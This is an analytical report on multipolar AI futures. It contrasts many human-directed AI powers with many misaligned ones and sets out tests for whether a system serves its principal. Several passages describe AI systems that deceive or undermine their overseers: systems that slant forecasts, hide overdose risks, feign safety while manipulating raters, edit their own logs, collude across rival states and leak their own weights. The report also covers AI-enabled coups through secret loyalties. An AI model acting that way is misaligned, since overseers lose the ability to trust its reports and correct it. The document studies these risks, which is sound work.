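# Many AI powers under human direction and many misaligned AI powers: how the two worlds differ

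## What it means for AI power to be spread among many systems

Writers on the long-term future of AI often ask whether one AI system will dominate the world or several will hold power. In a multipolar world, several AI systems, or the groups that hold them, have comparable power and none can overrule the rest. The systems may serve rival human factions, such as states, companies or movements, each of which directs its own AI against the others. Or the systems may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals nobody intended and would keep pursuing them against the wishes of the people they nominally work for. The term "multipolar" covers both cases because it refers only to the number of powers, but people's prospects in the two cases are very different.

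Suppose there are six equally strong AI systems, each officially belonging to a different state. Each runs in its state's data centres, guards its networks, plans its military purchases and drafts its side of every treaty. In one world, all six obey their governments. If a cabinet decides to give up a disputed island, the system that was planning the island's defence plans the withdrawal instead. In the other world, each system follows orders only when they don't conflict with its own goals. If the order to give up the island does conflict with them, the system might deliberately lose the order, or produce a forecast so alarming that the cabinet changes its mind.

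From outside, the two worlds could look the same for a long time. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that a misaligned system with long-term aims may behave well for years after its release, because an open bid for power is not yet worth the risk of detection. Even wars between the six might look the same in both worlds. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that a military power that expects a rival to take over the world soon has reason to strike first, whether the rival is a human in command of an AI or the AI itself.

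An observer would count six AI powers in each world, and the two sets would also match in computing capacity, money and weapons. The worlds differ in what happens when a government and its AI system have conflicting goals, and finding that out requires tests other than counting the powers or measuring their resources.

### One power or many

The standard term for a world under one power is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that no other entity can thwart. A singleton does not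 need a ruler. Bostrom would also count a world where all advanced cultures had come to accept the same values, because everyone together would then act as one agency.

This definition applies whether people or machines make the decisions. Some later definitions are narrower. The textbook entry *What is an AI singleton?* covers only an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans, which excludes a human dictator with obedient machines. This report uses "unipolar" in the wider sense, to mean that one decision-maker, human or AI, can prevent any challenge to its rule.

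Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose eleventh chapter covers multipolar scenarios. *Superintelligence 17*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the chapter's first part, defines these as situations where no single agent takes over the world, and the Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry uses almost the same wording. Neither definition specifies who or what the several agents are, or who directs them.

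The chapter also argues that predicting a multipolar world requires studying how the agents interact, which predicting a singleton doesn't. If six systems obey six governments, their interaction is largely that of the governments, with their elections, alliances and grudges, but nobody has observed six misaligned systems interacting at that scale. The chapter's economic forecast also depends on whether the systems obey. It predicts that human wages will fall to roughly the price of machine substitutes, capital will earn all the income, and people who own capital will become very rich, provided that property rights stay strong. That assumption is natural if the machines obey their owners, but much less safe if they don't.

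Writers also disagree somewhat about what to count. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, count superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people. Bostrom counts decision-making agencies, so he would count a world government running a thousand obedient superintelligences as one power, though a count of machines would give a thousand. (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the systems seek power for themselves, so this case doesn't arise for them.) Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, requires that the competing systems have different goals and that none can destroy or control another. If five of the six states had bought copies of the same misaligned system, and the copies shared a goal, the five apparent rivals might really be one power.

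The number of AI powers depends partly on who directs the systems. One should count the people or groups giving the orders if the systems obey them, and otherwise the systems themselves, or blocs of systems that share the same goals.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Whether there are many powers or only one depends on whether any of them has what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other assets large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) defines this more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents. Under this very demanding standard, a power that could win most wars but would lose a city in each one does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

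What counts as a decisive strategic advantage depends on the time and place. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. A power that could ruin its five rivals but would ruin itself with them has no decisive advantage in this sense.

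The usual example is the American atomic monopoly of the late 1940s. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a newsletter essay on the concept, reports that several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union could build a usable arsenal, and that Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths. It is unclear whether the monopoly would have been enough for the United States to dominate the world. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter thought it would have been, had the United States attacked at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. The second commenter more or less admits that neither of them can prove the point.

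*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* draws a different lesson and includes willingness in the definition. An actor has the advantage only if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and could plausibly bring itself to do so. Bostrom keeps ability and willingness separate, which seems better here because scruples like Eisenhower's might differ between a government and a misaligned system, and a definition that includes them makes that difference harder to see.

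### Whose goals the systems pursue

An AI system's principal is the person or group whose instructions it is supposed to carry out. In the example, each of the six governments is the principal of one system.

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), gives the most widely used account of what it takes to serve a principal. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. The definition concerns motive rather than skill, so an aligned system can still misunderstand an order, miss a side effect, or build a dangerous successor by mistake. Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, and says that "what H wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying". In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he named this kind of alignment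 "intent alignment" and defined a misaligned system as one that isn't trying to do what we want.

Carlsmith draws the same distinction by defining misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A system that loses money on the stock market is incompetent if it misjudged a share price, but misaligned if it was never really trying to make money. Carlsmith compares the incompetent system to an employee who gives a bad presentation and the misaligned one to an employee who steals from the company. A misaligned grid controller that wrongly favours one town in a storm does harm, but it doesn't threaten the world, because it isn't trying to gain or keep power. The misaligned systems that matter here are those that try to gain or keep power.

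An AI can be aligned with its principal without being good, or even harmless. An AI that faithfully plans a massacre for a dictator is aligned with the dictator. This matters in a world of factions because a system perfectly aligned with one government can be a mortal danger to the citizens of the others.

A system's intent to serve its government also doesn't guarantee that the government can control it. The system might be so deeply embedded in the country's defences that nobody could switch it off. From here on, "human-directed system" means one that does what its principal intends and that the principal can redirect or stop.

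### Four cases

The number of powers and the direction of the systems are separate questions, and together they give four cases.

| | Human-directed | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **One power** | A state takes over its country's AI laboratories, gains a decisive lead and rules the world through systems that obey it. | One AI system escapes its developers' control and overpowers every government and every other AI. |
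| **Many powers** | Six states each command an AI system of equal strength, and each system obeys. | Six systems of equal strength each nominally belong to a state, and none obeys. |

Much of the literature compares only some of these cases. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes two unipolar scenarios, a "positive" one with government-backed laboratories and a "negative" one in which a single AI breaks out, and compares both with decentralised futures. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a single dominant AI with a fairly stable balance among many AIs that partly compete and partly cooperate. Both comparisons are reasonable starting points, but they could leave a reader thinking that there is only one kind of world with many AI powers.

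The word "positive" is also generous, because human direction doesn't determine who is in charge or how many other people will have a say. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI.

Real worlds may not fit into one cell either. If four of the six systems obeyed humans and two did not, the result would be a mixed multipolar world, with human-directed and misaligned systems of comparable power.

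### Why direction matters at least as much as number

Carlsmith's report makes a six-step argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilisation. Carlsmith first put the probability at about 5 percent and in 2022 raised it to more than 10 percent. Carlsmith is concerned with practically all humans permanently losing power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many," so the argument does not need a single AI that conquers the world. The report compares the human position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say even though no one person or institution rules the earth and human groups compete constantly.

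Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human agents, but adds that this doesn't necessarily make them harmless. In the example of the six states, then, some humans still hold power if the AI systems obey, even if those humans use it badly. If none of the systems obeys, the humans may have lost power, and dividing it among six misaligned systems instead of one changes which AIs hold it without returning any to humans.

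The analogy is limited because people shape the AI systems they build, while chimpanzees, as Carlsmith notes, had no part in designing humans. Carlsmith also doesn't treat human defeat as certain. Misaligned systems would have to contend with each other as well as with people, and some might settle for sharing power, though he thinks the situation would probably be dire by then and doubts the arrangement would last. His firmest claim is that if nearly all the most capable systems seek power in misaligned ways, and those systems also drive most scientific and economic growth, the human position looks tenuous.

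Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put more weight on the number of systems. They imagine that each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If only one superintelligence survives, there is a ten percent chance that it shares those values, whereas in a large population about a tenth will. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge the large population safer, provided that its members don't fight long wars with people caught in between.

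The thought experiment mixes the two questions, however. It is reassuring mostly because a tenth of the systems are aligned. If none were, people would have no advocates, however large the population of systems, and could only hope to find allies of convenience among systems that don't share their aims. Being aligned with humanity is also a stronger property than being obedient to one government, since a system that serves one of the six states is not an advocate for the citizens of the others. The number of powers still matters. With obedient systems, it may determine whether anyone can check a tyrant. But what a given number means for people depends on who directs the systems.

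### Three measures for comparing the worlds

The two multipolar worlds should be compared on something more specific than safety, such as human leverage. This is people's ability to change what powerful AI systems do, whether by command, law, bargaining or withholding cooperation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people might keep some leverage even among mostly misaligned superintelligences by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

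A world with many AI powers may also collapse into a world with one. For example, one of the six systems might find a way to disable the other five before they could mount a defence. A single power could also emerge in other ways, such as one system outgrowing the rest or the systems merging.

The last is recoverability, the chance that people at large regain control over their future after losing it. Bostrom's example is a world of ordinary states, where a country under ruinous rule may be overtaken by its competitors, lose its people to emigration, or find a model for revolution in a neighbouring country. None of these can happen under a bad singleton. But the neighbours in that example are human societies, and six misaligned systems might leave no such neighbour to flee to or learn from.

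## How to tell whether a system serves a faction or itself

Before handing its air defences to an AI system, a government can use three tests to judge whether the system serves it. It can ask what the system does when its own goals conflict with its orders, whether anyone can redirect or stop it, and whether the people in charge understand its actions well enough to see when they should. Each test can mislead when used alone, and some systems pass one and fail another.

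*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In the paper's account, this requires the ability to change one's goals later; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and subordinates whose goals agree well enough with one's own. The definition is meant to cover teachers and political parties as well as engineers. A government that depends on an AI system needs the same things, and the three tests check for most of them. The tests leave out capacity because a weak system can still be obedient.

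### What each test catches and misses

The order to give up the disputed island is an example of the first test. An obedient system may argue before it plans the withdrawal, but a system that loses the order or slants the forecast is serving itself.

This is the most direct test, but a government can rarely run it. A real conflict may not come up for years. When one does, the government may not notice, because an honest warning against withdrawal and a slanted one can contain the same words. A staged conflict helps only if the system can't tell it is staged.

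Disobedience can also pass for a mistake. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* is a fictional scenario from 2026, written with the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In it, an AI removes a rarely used safety check from a hospital network's medication-dispensing software to make it run faster, and four patients die. The change could pass for an ordinary bug, but researchers read the AI's reasoning records and find that it knew about the risk of overdose and didn't tell the engineers.

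It is easier to test whether the government can redirect or stop the system. The government can issue a new order or switch the system off for an afternoon. But success in peacetime proves little about whether the government could do the same in a crisis. If switching off the AI also means losing the radar, nobody will do it in wartime, and switching it off in one country doesn't stop copies running in another. The test also can't distinguish a loyal system from a misaligned one that its owners have securely contained, because both will stop when their owners cut the power.

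An off switch is useful only to someone who knows when to use it. Chin and colleagues list several ways the sensing part of control can fail, including distorted information, too little detail and indicators that lag behind events. An AI system that writes all the ministers' briefings could cause any of these failures, and the ministers would still feel well informed. In the scenario, Chinese researchers use their own AI to help them interpret American tests of a second AI. They don't know that the two AIs are already partners, and most come away doubting the tests.

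This test would be too strict if it required the principal to understand how the system works. Few ministers understand missile guidance, but the missiles still serve their governments. The principal has to understand enough to notice anything that would lead them to give a different order. In the island case, that includes whether the system reported its forecast honestly, but not how it computed the forecast.

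Rivals could provide an outside check. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation usually spends less on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) than a whole ecosystem does, and is therefore easier for an AI to deceive. Rival states have a motive to expose each other's systems, but also to lie about them. In the scenario, the United States correctly judges that a model is probably misaligned and shuts it down, but many other governments suspect it did so because the model refused to serve American dominance.

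### Systems that are hard to place

A system loyal to one dictator is human-directed and serves a faction of one person. It passes all three tests if the dictator runs them, because it follows his orders, he can redirect it, and he knows what it is doing. His citizens can't direct it at all. Chin and colleagues point out that control is relative, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost control.

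A harder case is a system that officially belongs to a republic but secretly obeys one general. It fails every test the cabinet runs but passes them all when the general runs them. It isn't misaligned in the sense used here, because a human intends what it does. For counting powers, the general is its principal, regardless of who has legal authority over it.

Suppose the dictator orders his system to hold the island at any cost and then dies, and the system goes on holding it. The system accepts orders from nobody else, so its goals don't conflict with its orders, but nobody can redirect it. Chin and colleagues count the disappearance of whoever sets the goals as a complete loss of the ability to set them, so the system is no longer human-directed. It isn't quite misaligned either, because its principal intended the goal, so neither definition covers this case.

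For people who live near the island, the dead man's system is much like a misaligned one, because no living person can command it. Its main advantage over a misaligned system is that everyone may know exactly what it is trying to do. If the builders made the system obey whoever is head of state, rather than that one man, it will take orders from his successor, who may not care about the island.

A system that obeys only while it gains from obeying is harder to detect. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes a hypothetical model called Alex, which understands how its developers train it. While people are in control, Alex earns the most reward by deliberately always appearing safe, and by secretly manipulating people in some cases where their misjudgements would lead them to reward it. Years of good behaviour would prove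 little, as with the patient system that Carlsmith describes. The informative test would be to give the system more to gain from disobeying than from obeying and see what it does, but nobody can safely run that test on a system that controls the air defences.

Such a system is misaligned, but its principal has real power over it for now. That power depends on circumstances outside the system. If a rival state offers the system more computing capacity, or its owners lose the means to shut it down, it may change sides even though its goals stay the same.

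In a mixed world, investigators have to test each system separately, and the results may not be clear enough to act on. In the scenario, the American government has two leading AIs examine each other: Elara-3, which is aligned with its developers, and Agent-4, which is not. Agent-4 has already edited its own logs, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's. The human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts down Agent-4 because it is more likely than not to be misaligned, and lets Elara-3 continue under extreme restrictions. That was the right decision, but for some time nobody in the government could have said with confidence whether both systems were loyal, only one was, or neither was.

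### When several systems may be one power

Rival states might also end up running much the same system. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, expects advanced AI systems to be aligned to a similar degree. Training such a system will cost far more than running it, so whoever trains the first one can run many copies, and most organisations will buy or license it instead of training their own. A state that refuses to depend on a foreign AI will probably still copy the method, because a failed training run is very expensive and everyone knows the first method worked. Each generation of AI helps to build the next and tends to pass on its alignment or misalignment. By the time more reckless developers can afford to experiment, their systems will be too far behind to matter much.

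If Hubinger is right, mixed worlds are unlikely. The systems will all be about equally aligned or all about equally misaligned. Misaligned ones would also find it easy to cooperate, and they could wait and turn on their owners at the same time. People might then get no warning from an early, failed attempt.

Readers disputed much of this argument. One expected AI systems to use similar algorithms but thought that alignment would depend on fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a general model to a particular job and will therefore vary between jobs. Hubinger replied that in a sufficiently general system, fine-tuning mostly changes which task the model does rather than its underlying goals. The same reader noted that people are built alike and still fail to cooperate, and that even identical systems can conflict if their goals refer to themselves. For example, two copies would be rivals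 if each had the goal of getting money into its own account. Hubinger thinks that AI systems will be much more alike than people are, and that copies could reach agreement on such differences.

Another argument, from engineering history, was that hostile countries built similar-looking fighter planes in the Second World War because competitors copy whatever works. Someone else pointed out that the Manhattan Project developed two quite different bombs at once because nobody was sure which would work. Perhaps the most practical worry was that a competitor might copy the useful parts of a method and skimp on the alignment. Hubinger answered that everyone will want alignment and that copying is the easiest way to get it, but this seems less convincing for a state that believes it is losing a race.

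Six copies of one obedient model, each directed by a different government, are still six powers because the governments want different things. Hubinger grants that aligned systems will pick up such differences from their users. Copies of a misaligned model don't have this source of disagreement. So the more alike AI systems turn out to be, the less likely a world of many misaligned systems is to contain many powers.

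A misaligned faction could also form without copies. One commenter thought that something must bind the members to the faction's goals, but that it would be enough for one AI to be able to align other AIs to itself. This may be much easier than aligning an AI with people, whose values are hard to measure. An AI that cares only about money, for example, might have little trouble building helpers that want to make it richer. People could therefore fail to align any AI with themselves and still face a well-coordinated bloc of AIs. Another participant thought that even this condition was stronger than necessary, since wartime armies contained spies and reluctant conscripts and still fought as armies.

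The number of such blocs would depend on how training goes wrong. The commenter thought that a system that fails to learn the goal its training rewards probably ends up with a random one, so separately trained systems would seldom have the same goal. Several blocs could then form, each around a different founder. Hubinger expects the failures to resemble each other, because training favours simple stand-ins for the intended goal. In that case there might be only one bloc. Both positions rest on intuitions about training, and the exchange didn't settle the question.

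States that run copies of the same model could test whether the copies are secretly working together by ordering them to attack each other. In the scenario, Agent-4 leaks its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and more than a dozen countries, including India and Pakistan, start to run it. If either of these two governments ordered its copy to cripple the other's, a copy that served its host would try to do it, while one that served Agent-4 would probably hold back and blame technical difficulties.

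### One draw or many

Arguments about whether many powers are safer than one usually assume one kind of system. The thought experiment by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, for example, is about autonomous AIs, most of them misaligned. Each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, and all of them are strategic, seek power and will improve themselves if they can. Their models also leave out the possibility that people detect and disable dangerous systems. So nobody can redirect or stop the AIs, and even those that share humanity's values act without human direction.

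Within that world, the argument relies on each system's alignment being independent of the others'. If each of six systems independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. With fifty systems, it is more than 99 percent. If Hubinger is right that the systems are all aligned or all misaligned together, the chance stays at 10 percent however many there are, and a larger population loses this advantage over a single system.

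With only six systems, it is slightly more likely than not that none is aligned, even if each system's alignment is independent of the others'. One aligned system might not be enough either, since Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could survive if a "critical mass" of the systems is aligned. Their other hope is that people could join a coalition, which requires only systems that find people useful, aligned or not.

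If the six systems obey six governments, none is aligned with humanity as a whole, and the 10 percent figure no longer applies. If we assume instead that 10 percent of governments are decent, a single world government would have a 10 percent chance of being decent, while in a world of many governments about a tenth would be.

This comparison differs from the original, though it looks the same, because the friendly superintelligence in the original advocates for all of humanity, while a decent government mostly looks after its own citizens. Everyone else benefits only if that government takes them in or fights on their behalf. Having many governments makes it more likely that some people live well, but it does little to improve any particular person's odds, since each person still has about a one in ten chance of a decent government.

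### The record of human governments

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues partly from history. Concentrated government has tended to go with totalitarianism, severe human rights abuses and even genocide, while institutions that divide power have been more resilient and better for the people under them. The paper also warns that an organisation with ultimate power attracts ruthless people, and that large institutions drift from their purpose and stifle progress. This evidence comes from human rulers and officials, so the argument is about the world of factions.

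The history of dictatorship bears only loosely on the choice between a unipolar and a multipolar world, because no government has ever ruled the whole world. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union concentrated power at home while competing with many other states. Their record is a good reason to divide power within a state, but six dictatorships with six obedient AI systems would be just as multipolar as six democracies. The record favours a multipolar world only if rivalry between states improves government inside them. It sometimes does, as when people can flee to a freer neighbour, but governments also use rivals as an excuse for emergency powers.

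The argument is even weaker in a world of misaligned systems. Dividing power among human officials protects the public partly because officials belong to the public. They have families, they will leave office one day, and they need soldiers, clerks and taxpayers who might refuse to cooperate. Six misaligned systems might check each other effectively, and might keep a rule against attacking each other's data centres for centuries, without protecting any humans. The resilience that the post values would then be bad for people, because it would make the arrangement harder for them to overturn.

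The post favours a multipolar future in which AI agents and people cooperate through shared institutions and norms. People would have a much better chance in such a world. But it requires AI systems that respect those institutions even when they could gain by ignoring them, and having many systems doesn't guarantee that.

### AIs against AIs, with people on both sides

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, doubts that dividing systems into aligned and misaligned is useful. He thinks future conflicts are more likely to set AIs against other AIs, with people on both sides, than to set AIs against people. In his view, an AI can only be aligned or misaligned with somebody in particular. An AI that serves North Korea is misaligned with the United States, and he sees an American AI's misalignment with North Korea as mostly the same problem in reverse. He blames wars mainly on the breakdown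 of the institutions that keep the peace, and notes that agents with different values can live together under law.

Barnett is right that a war of all AIs against all people is only one possibility, and people are divided enough to end up on different sides. A loyal North Korean system is also human-directed by the three tests, even if it is unwelcome in Washington. But his description covers two different cases. If North Korea commands the AI, its government can call off an attack. If the AI escaped from an American company and offered North Korea its services, the government has an ally that may leave when it gets a better offer.

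A critic debating Barnett raised the example of an AI that escapes and joins North Korea, and said this would never have happened if developers could reliably prevent misalignment. Barnett asked whether such an escape is a technical problem or a political one. It could well be both, but a peace treaty between the two governments wouldn't bind the AI.

The critic's better objection is that the AIs that don't escape may also be misaligned, and may not much care which side wins. There would then be people on both sides of the conflict, but they wouldn't control either side.

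*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* goes further and argues that superintelligent systems under human supervision could conspire without exchanging a message. Each would know that they would all do better by acting together against people, and could predict that the others would reach the same conclusion. They would have to be very good at predicting one another, and Barnett doubts that even copies of one system would automatically unite.

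The objection doesn't depend on a silent conspiracy, however. Late in the scenario, Agent-4 and China's leading AI, Deep-2, which is also misaligned, contact Elara-3 and negotiate a division of outer space. By then governments on both sides have exchanged threats and attacks, so the conflict looks much as Barnett expects. Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which decides to go ahead. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their own governments only about the arms control treaty that comes with the deal. Years later, as the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes fall, their leaders realise that the AIs had betrayed them.

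## What people can still do when rival factions command the AI systems

If all six systems in the example obey their governments, each head of government can still change what a system does by giving it a new order. Everyone else has to put pressure on their leader, hope that leader makes a deal with a rival one, or leave the country. AI affects all of these options, mostly by strengthening leaders and weakening everyone else.

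### Command and recall

An order to an army passes through thousands of people, any of whom may delay, soften or refuse it, but an order to an obedient AI system does not. A cabinet that changes its mind about a disputed island can call back its drones in seconds, but it can also send them just as quickly. A staff officer who thinks an attack is mad can ask for the order in writing, and the delay gives the minister a night to reconsider. An obedient system may raise the same objection, but it will act as soon as the minister overrules it.

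A person's command of an AI system depends on their access to it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe several levels. Anyone who can prompt a model can try to get it to break its rules. Retraining it on human ratings requires permission to fine-tune it. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal activity, requires access that usually only the developers have. Anyone who steals the model's weights, or downloads weights that a company has published, gets the same access as the developers.

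A citizen with an AI assistant can direct it, but only in matters like her tax return and her letters to the newspaper. The company that runs the assistant can overrule her, and her government may be able to overrule the company. Some models refuse harmful requests even from their own developers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give GPT-4 as an example, but they also point out that a small amount of further fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned before. Developers can therefore remove these refusals, either by choice or under government pressure.

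### Pressure on the people in command

In March 1920, mutinous troops occupied Berlin and installed the politician Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled and called a general strike. Workers stopped the trains and cut off the power, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him any money. Kapp controlled Berlin but couldn't run Germany without railwaymen and clerks, and he gave up within a week. With an obedient AI system to drive the trains, draft the decrees and move the money, he might have stayed in power.

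Elections also depend on the cooperation of soldiers and officials. If a president loses and refuses to leave, the vote removes him only if they start taking orders from the winner. If an AI system that answers to the president does their work instead, the votes still show what people want, but nobody with power has to act on them. Judges have the same problem, because they rely on other people to carry out their rulings.

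A legislature could try to write limits into law, allowing only elected leaders to use the most powerful systems and setting strict rules about when and how. The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks this wouldn't be enough. He compares an AI aligned with a political leader to a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the rules. If the leader breaks the rules, the AI won't resist, and the people who want to may be too weak.

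Strikes lose their force because a government that doesn't need people's labour is hardly affected when they withhold it. According to the description of the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, countries after the Industrial Revolution needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and keep up with their competitors, and this helped democracy to flourish. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of intellectual work, may reverse the trend. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also needed educated workers and were dictatorships anyway, so needing its citizens doesn't make a government democratic. But the argument requires only that this need helps democracy, and the Kapp affair suggests that it does.

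The workers with the most leverage now are probably those who build the AI systems. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Employers have to listen to these workers to some extent because they are very hard to replace. But the signatories also report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If that happens, the companies will need these workers less, and their leverage will weaken just when the signatories expect to want it most. The signatories also only made a request, which applies less pressure than a strike.

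### Coups with fewer people

A 2025 report by Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examines how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed many participants, any of whom can refuse or reveal the plan. The report describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems personally loyal to him. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then install throughout the government and army. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to overcome everyone else through planning, persuasion and hacking.

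The republic whose AI secretly obeys one general is an example of secret loyalty. The cabinet wrongly believes it commands the AI until the coup, after which the general no longer needs to hide the AI's loyalty.

After the coup there are still six powers, all of them human-directed. Foreign governments might notice little except that someone new signs the treaties. But the citizens of that republic have lost nearly all their leverage, because it consisted of influence over a cabinet that no longer matters.

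Rivalry could make such a coup harder or easier. If several companies in one country have comparable systems, no small group has exclusive access, and a competitor's system may help to expose a plot. But a government that fears rival states will probably want secrecy, a single national project and few people involved, all of which make a coup easier.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules that forbid AI systems to assist in coups, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the strongest systems. A system that refused plainly illegal orders would provide some of the resistance that Kapp met from civil servants. But it would have to be loyal to the law or to an office rather than to a person. Anyone who could retrain it could also remove its refusal, so those people would need to be watched as closely as the president.

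### The danger in obedience itself

Friederich goes further and argues that AGI is a catastrophic risk even if it works exactly as its operators intend. AGI would be far more capable than any human, so operators with a monopoly or near-monopoly on it would have more power than any existing technology can provide. They might use this power well at first, but people change when they hold power, and others eventually replace them. Friederich thinks that, given enough time, someone will almost certainly use it to cause a catastrophe, such as a war of extermination or a permanent dictatorship.

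He contrasts this with misalignment using a distinction from Bostrom. Misaligned AGI is mainly a "transition risk", which is high at first and falls close to zero once developers know how to align their systems and do so. Aligned AGI is a "state risk", which lasts as long as the systems exist.

The duration matters because a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that a given government has a 1 percent chance each year of falling into the hands of someone who would use its AI for a catastrophe. Over a century, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With six governments and independent risks, the chance that it happens to at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent, though it is much less likely that all six will be in such hands at once.

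The calculation assumes that the annual risk stays constant, which it may not. Countries sometimes get better at keeping would-be tyrants out of office, and if the risk falls quickly enough, the total risk over all future years can stay small. Friederich's argument is strongest where AI has weakened the usual safeguards against them, such as elections, courts and uncooperative officials. It is weaker where nobody has anything like a monopoly, and he accepts that several operators might restrain one another.

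Friederich himself suggests building AGI that isn't intent-aligned. It would respect human rights and resist capture by any individual, as a constitutional court or an independent university is supposed to. By the tests used in the previous section, such a system wouldn't be human-directed, because no person could redirect it. People would deliberately give up command to keep the wrong person from having it. That may be a good trade if the system's values are right, but nobody could correct them if they were slightly wrong. Friederich admits that his ideas about how to arrange this are tentative.

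Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that both aligned and misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but they don't think the choice between them is a strict dilemma. They ask whom a system is aligned to, and call this group the alignment target. If the target is one cabinet, the system gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside it, including its own country's citizens. If the target is everyone whose interests matter morally, the definition of alignment no longer implies that alignment makes misuse more likely.

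In practice it probably does anyway. The methods that developers use to make a model helpful and honest work for almost any goal, so a later owner can use them to retrain the same model for a different one. The developers of constitutional AI, a method in which a model, rather than people, gives the training feedback, acknowledged that it makes harmful systems easier to train. Without any alignment, a would-be dictator would have a powerful system that he couldn't rely on to carry out a plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that several influential alignment techniques, to the extent that they work, are likely to reduce the risk of an AI takeover and increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They call the matter "necessarily speculative" and look at only a few techniques.

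They also distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match its principal's goals now, from dynamic alignment, where the system's goals follow the principal's as they change. The system left guarding the island after its dictator died had only static alignment. Dynamic alignment makes misuse easier because the owner can revise a long plan while carrying it out. Calling off an attack requires the same ability to revise, so dynamic alignment also gives people leverage through command.

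Some measures could reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before a release, and making companies liable for harm their systems cause. Publishing model weights is harder to judge. It gives more people the chance to misuse a model and makes it harder to ensure that whoever runs the model keeps it aligned, but it also helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few owners from having all the power.

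They also think that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover by AI. Social arrangements can do little once a sufficiently powerful system is trying to disempower humanity, whereas misuse depends on who has access, what they want and who is watching them. This is an advantage of the world of factions, but only for people who have some say in those arrangements.

### Bargaining between leaders

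Leaders can also change what rival systems do by making agreements with the people who command them. If two governments agree to keep their AI systems out of each other's power grids, obedient systems will stay out. Ordinary citizens don't take part in these talks, although they often benefit.

Agreements about AI are harder to check than agreements about missiles. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but satellite images can't reveal how capable a model is. A proposal from the AI companies shows how much trouble this causes even among rivals in the same country.

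On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. The company says it lost ground to competitors because it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

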